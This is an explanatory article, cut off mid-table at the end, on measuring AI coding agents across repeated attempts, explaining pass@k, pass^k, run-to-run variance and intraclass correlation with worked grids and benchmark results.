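# Reliability and peak success when AI coding assistants repeat the same task: pass@k, run-to-run variance and intraclass correlation

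## What is recorded when a coding assistant attempts the same task many times?

An AI coding assistant is software that writes or changes computer programs in response to requests in ordinary language. The simplest kind suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. A coding agent works through a whole job, such as fixing a reported bug, on its own. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) describes such an agent as a large language model combined with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands.

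The program that connects the model to those tools is the harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, define it as what controls the model's input, which tools the model can use and whether the work continues. The same model can do better in some harnesses than in others, so a test result describes the combination of model and harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also uses "agent" to mean the two together in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

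*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The agent reads the task, forms a plan, calls a tool, looks at the result and tries the next step, until it judges the job finished or its budget runs out. A single job can involve dozens of tool calls. If the agent is given the same job again with the files reset, it may fail where it succeeded before. To measure how often that happens, researchers run the agent repeatedly and record each result.

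### Tasks, attempts and verifiers

A task is one programming problem with a fixed starting state and a fixed way of judging the result. A typical task consists of a software project as it stood on a certain day and the text of a bug report. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate a desktop computer, likewise represents a task as an initial state and an instruction.

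An attempt, or run, is one independent try at a task by the same agent under the same settings. (Anthropic calls it a "trial".) Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026) built IDE-Bench, a set of 80 tasks, from eight unpublished code repositories. To keep attempts independent, each one starts in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the system and its files, so nothing left over from an earlier attempt can affect it. Retries within an attempt do not count separately. If an agent writes a fix, sees it crash and rewrites it ten times, that is still one attempt.

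The verifier is whatever determines if an attempt succeeded. For code this is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code and compare its behaviour with what the task's makers expect. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 issues from public Python projects, has two sets of tests for each issue. One set fails on the old code and should pass after the repair, and the other already passes and should continue to pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that an attempt resolves the issue only if it passes both sets. Any other outcome is a failure, whatever the reason. When Nguyen (2026) tested a small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a run that hit a limit or ended without a patch was recorded as unsolved, just like a run with a wrong patch.

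This all-or-nothing rule discards information. The alternative is to record the share of tests passed, which Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024), in *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, call the test pass rate. Jiang and colleagues gave an agent five SWE-bench Verified tasks, one attempt each. Its patches passed 80% of the tests on average, but it resolved only one of the five tasks. One failed patch passed 644 of 646 tests. The two it failed checked the requested change, while the other 644 were old tests, which mostly confirm that nothing else broke. A high share can therefore mean very little, but it can also mean a near miss. On one IDE-Bench task, Mateega and colleagues found that three models each passed 91.7% of the tests on all five attempts, and all fifteen attempts counted as failures.

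Ten tests of one program are ten checks on a single attempt, and they contain no information about what the agent would write next time. Jiang and colleagues therefore warn against treating the tests in a suite as repeated attempts, although both produce a row of passes and fails.

Verifiers also make mistakes. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark, the part that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has similar problems. It also requires a solution to pass new tests without breaking existing functions, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description called for one space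 while the hidden test expected two. Other tests in the same benchmark check so little that incomplete solutions pass. In all of these data sets, "success" means that the verifier accepted the solution, so the verifier's mistakes can affect every number calculated from them.

### Why the same request can produce different code

A language model writes code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same request can therefore draw different tokens, and each run then continues from its own text. The resulting code may differ only in a variable name or may use a completely different algorithm. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*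 that agents' results changed from run to run even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and every run should be identical.

A model can write different code on every attempt and still get the same result. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked the model Mistral Medium 50 times, at temperature 0, for the same data structure in Python. The model wrote 50 distinct programs, and all 50 passed their tests, though the model had written those tests itself, which makes them a weak check on the code. On a similar request in Rust, with tests that Jacopin supplied, it again wrote 50 distinct programs, but only 31 compiled and passed. A benchmark records whether each program passes, so it would show variation between attempts only on the Rust task.

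### The task-by-attempt grid

The basic data are a grid with a row for each task and a column for each attempt. Each cell holds a pass or a fail. Here is a small invented example with six tasks and five attempts at each:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Success count | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 | 1.0 |
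| B | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 5 | 1.0 |
| C | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | 4 | 0.8 |
| D | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | 2 | 0.4 |
| E | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0.0 |
| F | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 | 0.0 |
| Tasks solved | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 of 30 | 0.53 |

Real grids are larger. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 500 tasks ten times for every agent and setting they tested.

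Each column is one benchmark run, with one attempt at every task. Someone who ran the benchmark only once would have reported a score of 33%, 50% or 67%, depending on luck. The average over all 30 cells is 53%.

Each row covers one task. If the attempts are independent and the agent doesn't change between them, the order of passes and fails carries no information about the agent, so only the number of successes matters. Task D's two successes, for example, could have come on any two of its five attempts. The counts 5, 5, 4, 2, 0, 0 are enough to calculate the common scores for repeated attempts, including pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (the chance that all k succeed), as well as the intraclass correlation, which compares variation between tasks with variation between attempts at the same task.

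The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt by this agent at this task succeeds. It can't be observed directly, and each task has its own p. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent with a 90% success rate on one task and 50% on another. The observed share in the last column is an estimate of p, but a rough one with only five attempts. If the true p on task A were 0.8, the agent would still pass all five attempts about one time in three, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. With a single attempt, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, so for a task where p is 0.6 it would be off by at least 0.4.

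Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort tasks by how many attempts succeeded into those solved consistently, inconsistently and never. In the example each group has two tasks, but over eight runs of 128 tasks, Nguyen's small agent always solved 10, sometimes solved 35 and never solved 83. A stronger model, Qwen-3.8-Max, solved 62.5% of the game-programming tasks in *GameLogicBench* (2026) at least once in three attempts and 27.8% all three times. It therefore sometimes solved 34.7% and never solved 37.5%.

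These labels describe only the observed attempts. A task with p = 0.1 stays unsolved through eight attempts 43% of the time, so some of Nguyen's 83 "never" tasks are probably hard rather than impossible. Further attempts can move a task from "always" or "never" into the middle group but cannot move it back, so a three-attempt study and an eight-attempt study are not directly comparable on this split.

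A row of zeros may also result from a faulty verifier. If the hidden test requires two spaces and the task specifies one, an agent that follows the instructions will fail every time. According to Anthropic's guide, a broken task is the most likely explanation when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts. This explanation fits Nguyen's data less well, because Nguyen kept only tasks where a known correct patch passed the tests and an empty patch failed them. Nguyen's model was small, and most of the tasks were probably too hard for it.

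### The variance of a pass or a fail

Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Over many attempts at one task the mean of these numbers approaches p. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A pass lies 1 − p above the mean and happens with probability p, and a fail lies p below the mean and happens with probability 1 − p. This gives

variance = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which brings it back to the scale of the outcomes themselves.

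The variance, p(1 − p), is zero when p is 0 or 1, because every attempt then ends the same way. It rises to a maximum of 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5) at p = 0.5, because p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². It changes slowly near the maximum and faster towards the ends, so it is still 0.21 at p = 0.7 but only 0.09 at p = 0.9. With the observed shares used for p, task C has a variance of 0.16 and task D of 0.24, while the other four tasks have none. C and D therefore account for all the variation in the bottom row of the grid, which ranges from two tasks solved to four.

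When attempts are scored pass/fail, the success rate p completely determines the variance, so an agent cannot be both very successful and very erratic on the same task. With a continuous score, two agents can have the same average and quite different spreads. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used such a score when they had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays and rated each attempt by the accuracy of the predictions.

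The formula is also symmetric, so a task the agent solves nine times in ten has the same variance as one it solves one time in ten.

### Succeeding often, succeeding every time, and behaving the same way every time

Everyday talk about a "dependable" assistant runs together three properties, which come apart in the grid.

The average measures how often an agent succeeds, and it was 53% in the example. Reliability, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues define it, means success on every attempt, which the agent achieved on two of the six tasks. Agents with the same average can differ in how many tasks they solve every time. On *GameLogicBench*, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both solved 34.7% of tasks on average over three attempts, but GLM-5.2 solved 22.2% of tasks all three times and Kimi-K3 only 15.3%. With so few attempts, the gap could be partly chance, but much larger gaps are mathematically possible.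 An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half averages 50%. An agent with p = 0.5 on every task has the same average, but it would succeed on all of five attempts at a given task only about 3% of the time.

Consistency is how alike the outcomes of repeated attempts are, whether they are successes or failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates it by dividing the variance of a task's outcomes by the maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1, which equals (2p − 1)². (The paper uses "reliability" more broadly, for a family of properties that includes consistency.) The six tasks score 1, 1, 0.36, 0.04, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.73. Tasks E and F score 1 because the agent failed every attempt at them, and its average would also have been 1 if it had failed all thirty attempts.

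*SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark for improving code without changing what it does, ran each agent five times and found that some varied little between runs because their performance was consistently limited.

An agent's runs can also differ in how they reach an outcome. Rabanser and colleagues separately score whether an agent takes similar actions each time and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Mistral Medium's 50 different Python programs all passed, so they are perfectly consistent if only outcomes are measured.

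## What do pass@k and pass^k measure, and why can they rank models differently?

pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k") turn repeated attempts into a single score in opposite ways. For pass@k one success in k attempts at a task is enough, while pass^k requires k out of k, and both are averages over tasks. At k = 1 both equal pass@1, the average success rate. As k rises, pass@k can only go up or stay level and pass^k can only go down or stay level. Some models move a lot and others hardly at all, so the order of two models can depend on which score one looks at.

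### From a search budget to pass@k

The idea behind pass@k is older than the name. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in near-English, into C++. The system proposed up to 100 translations of each line and combined them into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. It stopped when a program compiled and passed a set of public tests, or when it reached a limit of B trials, each consisting of one compilation and test run. The "success rate at B" was the share of programs solved within that limit. The most probable program alone was correct about a quarter of the time. With 100 trials, the success rate rose to 44.7%.

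Those trials were not independent attempts in the sense used here, because the search went down a ranked list. The system also had to submit one final program, which had to pass both the public and the hidden tests.

The present form of the measure comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They credited the measure to Kulal and colleagues but called it pass@k, and they drew the k programs independently from the model. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% when at least one of 100 samples had to be correct.

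Individual problems show how the score can climb so far. Chen and colleagues present three that a single Codex sample solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, at least one success is practically certain on the first two and has a 39% chance on the third. The average over the three problems rises from 0.36 at k = 1 to 0.80 at k = 100 with no change to the model.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

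The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at every task and count the tasks with at least one pass. Chen and colleagues warned that this gives a noisy result, since each task contributes only a 0 or a 1 and a single lucky attempt can flip it. They made more attempts than they needed (n = 200 per problem, for k up to 100), counted the number c that passed, and calculated for each task

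1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. There are n − c failed attempts, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. If there are fewer than k failures, no such group exists and the estimate is 1.

Task D in the six-task grid above passed on attempts 2 and 5 and failed on the other three. Three of the ten possible pairs of attempts (1 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 4) contain no pass, so the pass@2 estimate for D is 0.7. Task C failed only once, so every pair contains a pass and the estimate is 1, as it is for A and B. The estimate for E and F is 0. The average over the six tasks is 3.7/6, or 0.617.

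This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true value if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. Any two of the five attempts are independent, so both fail with probability (1 − p)². Averaging over all ten pairs reduces the noise without changing the expected value. The same argument works for any k up to n but not beyond, so five attempts give no unbiased estimate of pass@10.

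If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Replacing p with the observed share c/n underestimates this chance on average. For task D it gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, lower than 0.7, and for the whole grid it gives 0.600. As Chen and colleagues explain, the substitution amounts to drawing k attempts from the n *with replacement*, so the same attempt can be drawn twice. A failure drawn twice counts as two failures, whereas a real second attempt might have passed.

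For k = 2, the shortcut underestimates pass@k by an average of exactly p(1 − p)/n, the variance of a single attempt divided by the number of attempts. The error is zero on tasks a model always or never solves and largest on tasks it solves about half the time. It also shrinks as n grows, so running the same model more times makes it seem better, and comparing models with different numbers of attempts would be unfair. Chen and colleagues found that the underestimate had not fully disappeared even with more than five times as many attempts as k.

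A worse mistake is to average the pass rates across tasks before applying the formula. The grid has 16 passes in 30 attempts, a rate of 0.533, which gives a pass@2 of 1 − (1 − 0.533)² = 0.782. But the grid's pass@2 cannot exceed 0.667, because two of the six tasks never passed. Pooling treats a second attempt at E as if it were as likely to pass as one at A. Because a retry repeats the same task, the score has to be calculated for each task before averaging. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the same instruction for both pass@k and pass^k whenever k is greater than 1.

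### pass^k and its estimator

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, in *τ-bench*, which tests customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and an attempt succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. They argued that pass@k shows whether a model can find a solution when code has good tests. They wanted pass^k for tasks such as changing flight bookings, where an agent has to get the same request right for one customer after another.

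The estimator for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of groups of k attempts that contain only passes. It is the pass@k calculation with passes and failures swapped. On task D only one pair in ten (attempts 2 and 5) consists of two passes, so the estimate is 0.1. On task C six pairs do, which gives 0.6. With 1 for A and B and 0 for E and F, the grid's pass^2 is 2.7/6, or 0.45.

Here the shortcut, (c/n)^k, errs in the other direction. It gives 0.467 on the grid, too high by the same 0.017 by which the pass@2 shortcut was too low. Milletarì and Kundu trace the bias to the shape of the curve p^k, which bends upwards. Suppose the true p is 0.9 and the observed share comes out at 0.8 half the time and at 1.0 the other half. For k = 5 the two results are 0.33 and 1, which average 0.66, while the true value is 0.59. A lucky run adds more than an unlucky one takes away. (Pooling all the tasks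 errs downwards for pass^k: 0.533² is 0.284, because the average hides the two tasks that passed every time.)

The unbiased version also has a drawback. It is zero for any task with fewer than k passes, so at k = n a task with 19 passes out of 20 scores the same as one with none. When k = n, pass@k is simply the share of tasks with at least one pass, and pass^k is the share that passed every time. The 62.5% and 27.8% that Qwen-3.8-Max reached on GameLogicBench are its pass@3 and pass^3.

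Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks at the first attempt, while its pass^8 was about 25%. If its success probability had been 0.61 on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded almost every time on a fair number of tasks and much less often on others. Both pass@k and pass^k depend on the average success rate and on how unevenly successes are spread across tasks. The intraclass correlation also measures this unevenness.

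### How two models change places

Two hypothetical models repeatedly attempt the same ten tasks. Model A always solves eight and never solves the other two. Model B has a 0.6 probability of solving each task on any attempt.

| k | A: pass@k | B: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
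| 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

A's scores are the same for every k, because repeated attempts at a task always give the same result. B fails all five attempts at a task with probability 0.4⁵, about 0.01, so its pass@5 is 0.99. It succeeds on all five with probability 0.6⁵, so its pass^5 is about 0.08. With five attempts per task, as in IDE-Bench, B is therefore well ahead on pass@5, but A's pass^5 is about ten times B's. B's pass@k is already higher than A's at k = 2.

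B's advantage comes entirely from the two tasks that A never solves. On the other eight, A leads at every k. If A were at least as likely as B to succeed on every task, B could not lead at any k. A reversal therefore means that the model with the lower average is more likely to succeed on at least one task.

Occasional success is enough for pass@k because one success in k attempts earns full credit and further successes add nothing. With k = 5, raising a model's success probability on one task from 0 to 0.1 increases pass@5 on that task by 0.41, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only 0.00001. For pass^5, the two gains are reversed. If the average success probability across tasks is fixed, pass@k is highest when every task has the same probability, and pass^k is highest when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest.

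A model can have a higher pass@k than model A even if its chance of solving each task is low. With a 28% chance on every task, its pass@5 is already higher than A's. With a 2% chance on every task, its pass@100 is 0.87, compared with 0.80 for A, although it would fail 49 times out of 50 in ordinary use. As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which p is above zero, and pass^k approaches the share on which p is exactly 1. Milletarì and Kundu describe pass@k at large k as a measure of task coverage, since it shows which tasks a model has any appreciable chance of solving but little about how often it solves them.

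In practice, few success probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, so a large k lowers pass^k and raises pass@k. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^20 of 0.82 and a pass^100 of 0.37. Both scores are therefore hard to interpret without the value of k.

Changing the sampling temperature can move a single model between A's pattern and B's. Chen and colleagues tested a 679-million-parameter version of Codex at different temperatures and found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of a hundred has to work.

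### The reversal in measured models

The clearest recent case is Thinkingbox, a benchmark from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. It is not a coding test. Its 507 tasks are business workflows such as refunding an order, changing a hotel booking or granting an employee access to a system. The agent talks to a simulated user and works through software tools, and an attempt passes only if the database ends in exactly the required state with no extra changes. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Five of them show the pattern:

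| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as reported | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 (7.5%) |

Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models, and Claude Opus 5 has the highest pass^20. Claude Opus 5 ranks ninth on pass@20, behind even Kimi-K2.6, which succeeds on 38% of first attempts. The gaps between Kimi-K3 and Claude Opus 5 are too large for the choice of tasks to explain, since their 95% intervals are more than eight percentage points apart on pass@20 and more than 22 apart on pass^20.

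GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have first-attempt success rates (pass@1) within a percentage point of each other, but Kimi-K3 was much less consistent when it repeated a task. It sometimes passed and sometimes failed on 408 of the 507 tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so on only 129, and on the rest it either passed all 20 times or failed all 20 times.

The reported pass^20 figures use the shortcut, (c/n)^k. Li and colleagues chose it despite its bias because the unbiased estimator gives so many zeros for weak models. The unbiased estimate, shown in the table's last column, lowers Kimi-K3 from 17.6% to 13.4% and leaves Claude Opus 5 unchanged. The shortcut therefore overstates the erratic model's score, as the theory predicts, but these five models rank the same either way.

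Two other features of the test affect pass^20 in particular. The simulated user words its replies differently each time, so the 20 attempts are not exact repeats of one conversation. Li and colleagues also count model connection errors and other system faults as failed attempts. If such faults affected 1% of attempts, an otherwise perfect agent's pass^20 would fall to 82%, while its pass@20 would stay at practically 100%. Some of the unreliability in the table may therefore come from how the models were hosted, though that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

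*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collects HumanEval scores that show an older and much smaller reversal in coding. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 beat Code-LLaMA-Python-13B at pass@1 (47.0% to 43.3%) but trailed it at pass@10 (74.9% to 77.4%) and pass@100 (92.1% to 94.1%). These differences of two to four points are weak evidence, because the scores come from different papers and the survey notes that published HumanEval results for the same model disagree.

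A model that looks erratic can still keep its rank under pass^k. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, gives Kimi-K3 a pass@3 of 87.62% and a pass^3 of 58.82%, compared with 82.97% and 57.59% for GPT-5.5. Kimi-K3's score drops more between the two metrics, but it leads on both. Succeeding on all three attempts is much easier than succeeding on all twenty, so the order might well change at a larger k.

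Further training can also raise a model's pass^k while barely changing its pass@k at large k. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on business workflows, rewarding attempts that passed, and its pass@1 on Thinkingbox rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions at larger k, the difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost vanished at pass@20, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

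### What pass@k is good for

Pass@k is still useful when a trustworthy verifier exists. It measures how often a developer would get working code by running the assistant k times, running the tests on each result and keeping one that passes. Model B is better than model A in that setting because, with five attempts per task, it solves nearly all ten tasks, while A never solves more than eight. The failed attempts use computing time but do no other harm if they run in isolated copies of the project.

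However, most of the gain from drawing more samples depends on having tests to choose among them. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples. They also tried choosing without the tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single sample. When they generated 100 samples and picked the one whose tokens the model gave the highest probability on average, it solved 44.5%. When they used the tests to pick, it solved 77.5%, so choosing without the tests achieved only about a sixth of the improvement. A programmer who gets one suggestion in an editor, with no tests for it yet, is in a situation much closer to the first two cases than to the third.

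Tests that wrongly accept incorrect programs inflate pass@k more as k grows. Suppose the tests for a task accept one in fifty incorrect programs. A model that produces only incorrect programs would still get credit for the task 87% of the time at k = 100. A high pass@100 may therefore partly reflect how many chances the model had to get an incorrect program accepted.

Pass@k is also useful for developing models. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce but usually doesn't, and that further training may make these more frequent. They add that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve after training.

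### A Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k is noisy with few attempts, especially when k is close to n, and that rankings based on it can change from one evaluation to the next. It proposes estimating each task's success probability by Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a statement of which values are plausible before any data) and updates it with the results.

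A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible at the start. With this prior, the updated average for a task with c passes in n attempts is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Task A in the grid, with five passes out of five, gets 6/7 or 0.86 instead of 1, and task E, with none, gets 1/7 or 0.14 instead of 0. These less extreme estimates seem sensible after only five attempts. The mean over the six tasks is 0.52. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability given the prior and the data. For the grid, the 95% interval is roughly 0.41 to 0.64.

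Hariri and colleagues' rule is not to declare a winner when the intervals overlap. A second model that passed 20 of the 30 attempts, against 16 in the grid, would have an estimate of 0.62, and under this rule the two would be unranked. The rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the models is fairly well established. They also give a formula for the probability that a ranking is correct.

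The method was tested on simulated models and on 11 real ones answering questions from four mathematics contests, with 80 attempts per question, but it was not tested on code. On one contest, HMMT, the Bayesian ranking settled after about 44 attempts on average, and the pass@k rankings took about 70. On another, BrUMO, the Bayesian ranking took 27 and the pass@k rankings took 49.

That comparison needs care because the reference ranking was the Bayesian method's own result after all 80 attempts. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimate is the average success rate pulled slightly towards one half, so it always ranks models with equal numbers of attempts in the same order as pass@1. The experiment therefore measured how quickly the pass@k ranking converges to the pass@1 ranking. For models A and B it would never converge, however many attempts anyone made, because the true values of the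 two scores rank them differently. Some of the apparent slow convergence in the contests could have the same cause.

Hariri and colleagues offer a more stable estimate of pass@1 with a realistic margin of error. It doesn't measure consistency, because models with the same average get the same estimate regardless of how their successes are spread across the tasks.

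## How are differences between tasks separated from differences between attempts?

The 30 cells of the six-task grid contain 16 passes and 14 failures. Some of this variation comes from the tasks, because the agent always passed A and never passed E. The rest comes from the attempts, because repeated attempts at the same task, C or D, gave different results. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, separates the two parts exactly. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from the tasks.

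### Splitting the variance

If someone picks a task at random and attempts it once, the chance of a pass is pass@1, the average of p across tasks, written here as m. The total variance of the result is m(1 − m), just as the variance on a single task is p(1 − p).

Within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p), which equals m minus the average of p². Between-task variance is the variance of p across tasks, which equals the average of p² minus m². Adding them cancels the average of p² and leaves m − m²:

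total variance = variance of p across tasks + average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m).

Milletarì and Kundu derive the same split and describe a pool of tasks that illustrates it. The agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three-quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest. Pass@1 is 0.35, so the total variance is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275. The variance within every task, p(1 − p), is 0.16, which leaves 0.0675 between tasks. The ICC is between-task variance divided by total variance, here 0.0675/0.2275, or 0.30.

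Pass@1 determines the total variance, so agents with the same pass@1 can differ only in how that variance is split between and within tasks. The hypothetical models A and B from the previous section are the two extremes of this split. Model A's results never change on repetition, so all of its variance (0.16) is between tasks and its ICC is 1. Model B has the same p on every task, so all of its variance (0.24) is within tasks and its ICC is 0.

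The ICC is also a correlation in the ordinary sense. If someone makes two attempts at each of many randomly chosen tasks, the ICC is the correlation between the results of the paired attempts. It therefore has a direct link to pass^2, which is the average of p²:

pass^2 = m² + ICC × m(1 − m).

In Milletarì and Kundu's pool, this gives 0.1225 + 0.0675 = 0.19. Pass@2 is 2m − pass^2, where m is pass@1. For a given pass@1, a higher ICC therefore raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount.

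### Estimating the two parts from a grid

Each task's true success probability is unknown. Substituting the task's observed share of passes, written p̂, underestimates the within-task variance and overestimates the between-task variance.

When a task with success probability p = 0.5 is attempted twice, the two results agree half the time. The observed success rate p̂ is then 0 or 1, so p̂(1 − p̂) is 0. The other half of the time, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.25. The average is 0.125, half the true variance of 0.25. With R attempts, the average is (R − 1)/R times the true variance, so multiplying by R/(R − 1) corrects the bias.

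Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, applied estimators with both corrections to 16 models, each of which attempted 99 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode five times. On the six-task grid, where R is also 5, the calculation goes like this:

1. For each task, multiply p̂(1 − p̂) by R/(R − 1), here 1.25. Task C gets 0.20, task D gets 0.30 and the other four get 0.
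2. Average over the six tasks. The within-task variance is 0.50/6, or 0.083.
3. Find the sample variance of the observed shares. Their squared distances from the mean of 0.533 add up to 1.093, and dividing by five (the number of tasks minus one) gives 0.219.
4. Subtract the within-task variance divided by R, which is 0.017. The between-task variance is 0.202.

The ICC is 0.202/(0.202 + 0.083), or 0.71.

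The two parts add up to 0.285, while m(1 − m) is only 0.249, because step 3 divides by five instead of six. Dividing by five treats the six tasks as a sample from a larger pool whose true mean is unknown. This correction is large with so few tasks, but its effect nearly disappears in real data. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its attempts at Zhou and colleagues' problems, so m(1 − m) is 0.241, and the estimated parts (0.054 within, 0.188 between) add up to 0.243.

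In the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have almost the same total variance, about 0.25, but it is divided differently between and within tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 53.3% of attempts and has a within-task variance of 0.042, which gives an ICC of 0.83. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 48.7% and has a within-task variance of 0.068, which gives an ICC of 0.73.

Separating these differences requires at least two attempts per task. With only one, the observed share p̂ is always 0 or 1, so p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, and the factor R/(R − 1) divides by zero. A table of single results looks the same whether the agent always solves one half of its tasks and never the other, or has a 50% chance of solving each one.

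### What happens without the subtraction

Step 4 is needed because observed shares differ even between equally hard tasks. It is easy to leave out because the result of step 3 already looks like the variance between tasks. If model B makes five attempts at each task and the true variance of p is zero, its shares scatter around 0.6 with an expected variance of 0.24/5, or 0.048. Without the subtraction, its ICC comes out at about 0.17 instead of 0.

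Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, covers the same error in estimates of how much AI models differ in ability. Its simulation gives the models abilities with a known variance and estimates each ability from test results. The variance of the estimates exceeds the true variance by the average squared standard error, and subtracting that amount recovers the true variance.

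The omission matters for *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which brought the ICC into agent evaluation and proposed that every agent benchmark report it beside accuracy. Psychologists and medical researchers had long used the ICC to check whether repeated measurements agree. Mustahsan and colleagues used two sets of questions, neither about coding. GAIA has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty that require reasoning, calculation and tools. FRAMES has 824 questions whose answers are spread across several documents; they sampled 50. Most models answered each question 64 times, and a language model judged the answers. A slower research agent answered each question only eight times.

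The ICCs ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on the three levels of GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The lowest was for GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's hardest level, where it answered 6.6% of trials correctly. Its ICC fell steadily from 0.428 with two trials per question to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attributed the fall to "regression to the mean", explaining that a few trials overstate the variance between questions. They concluded that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials on the two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest, and offered these numbers as a guide for planning tests.

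Their printed formula for between-task variance stops at step 3. It is simple to work out what such a formula gives on average when the true ICC never changes:

uncorrected ICC = (ICC + (1 − ICC)/R) / (1 + (1 − ICC)/R).

With a true ICC of 0.30 and two trials, the formula gives (0.30 + 0.35)/1.35, or 0.48. The "predicted" columns below are new calculations with this formula, not results from the paper. They assume a true ICC of 0.30 on Level 3 and 0.66 on Level 2.

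| Trials per question | GPT-4o, Level 3: published | Level 3: predicted | GPT-4o, Level 2: published | Level 2: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.48 | 0.706 | 0.71 |
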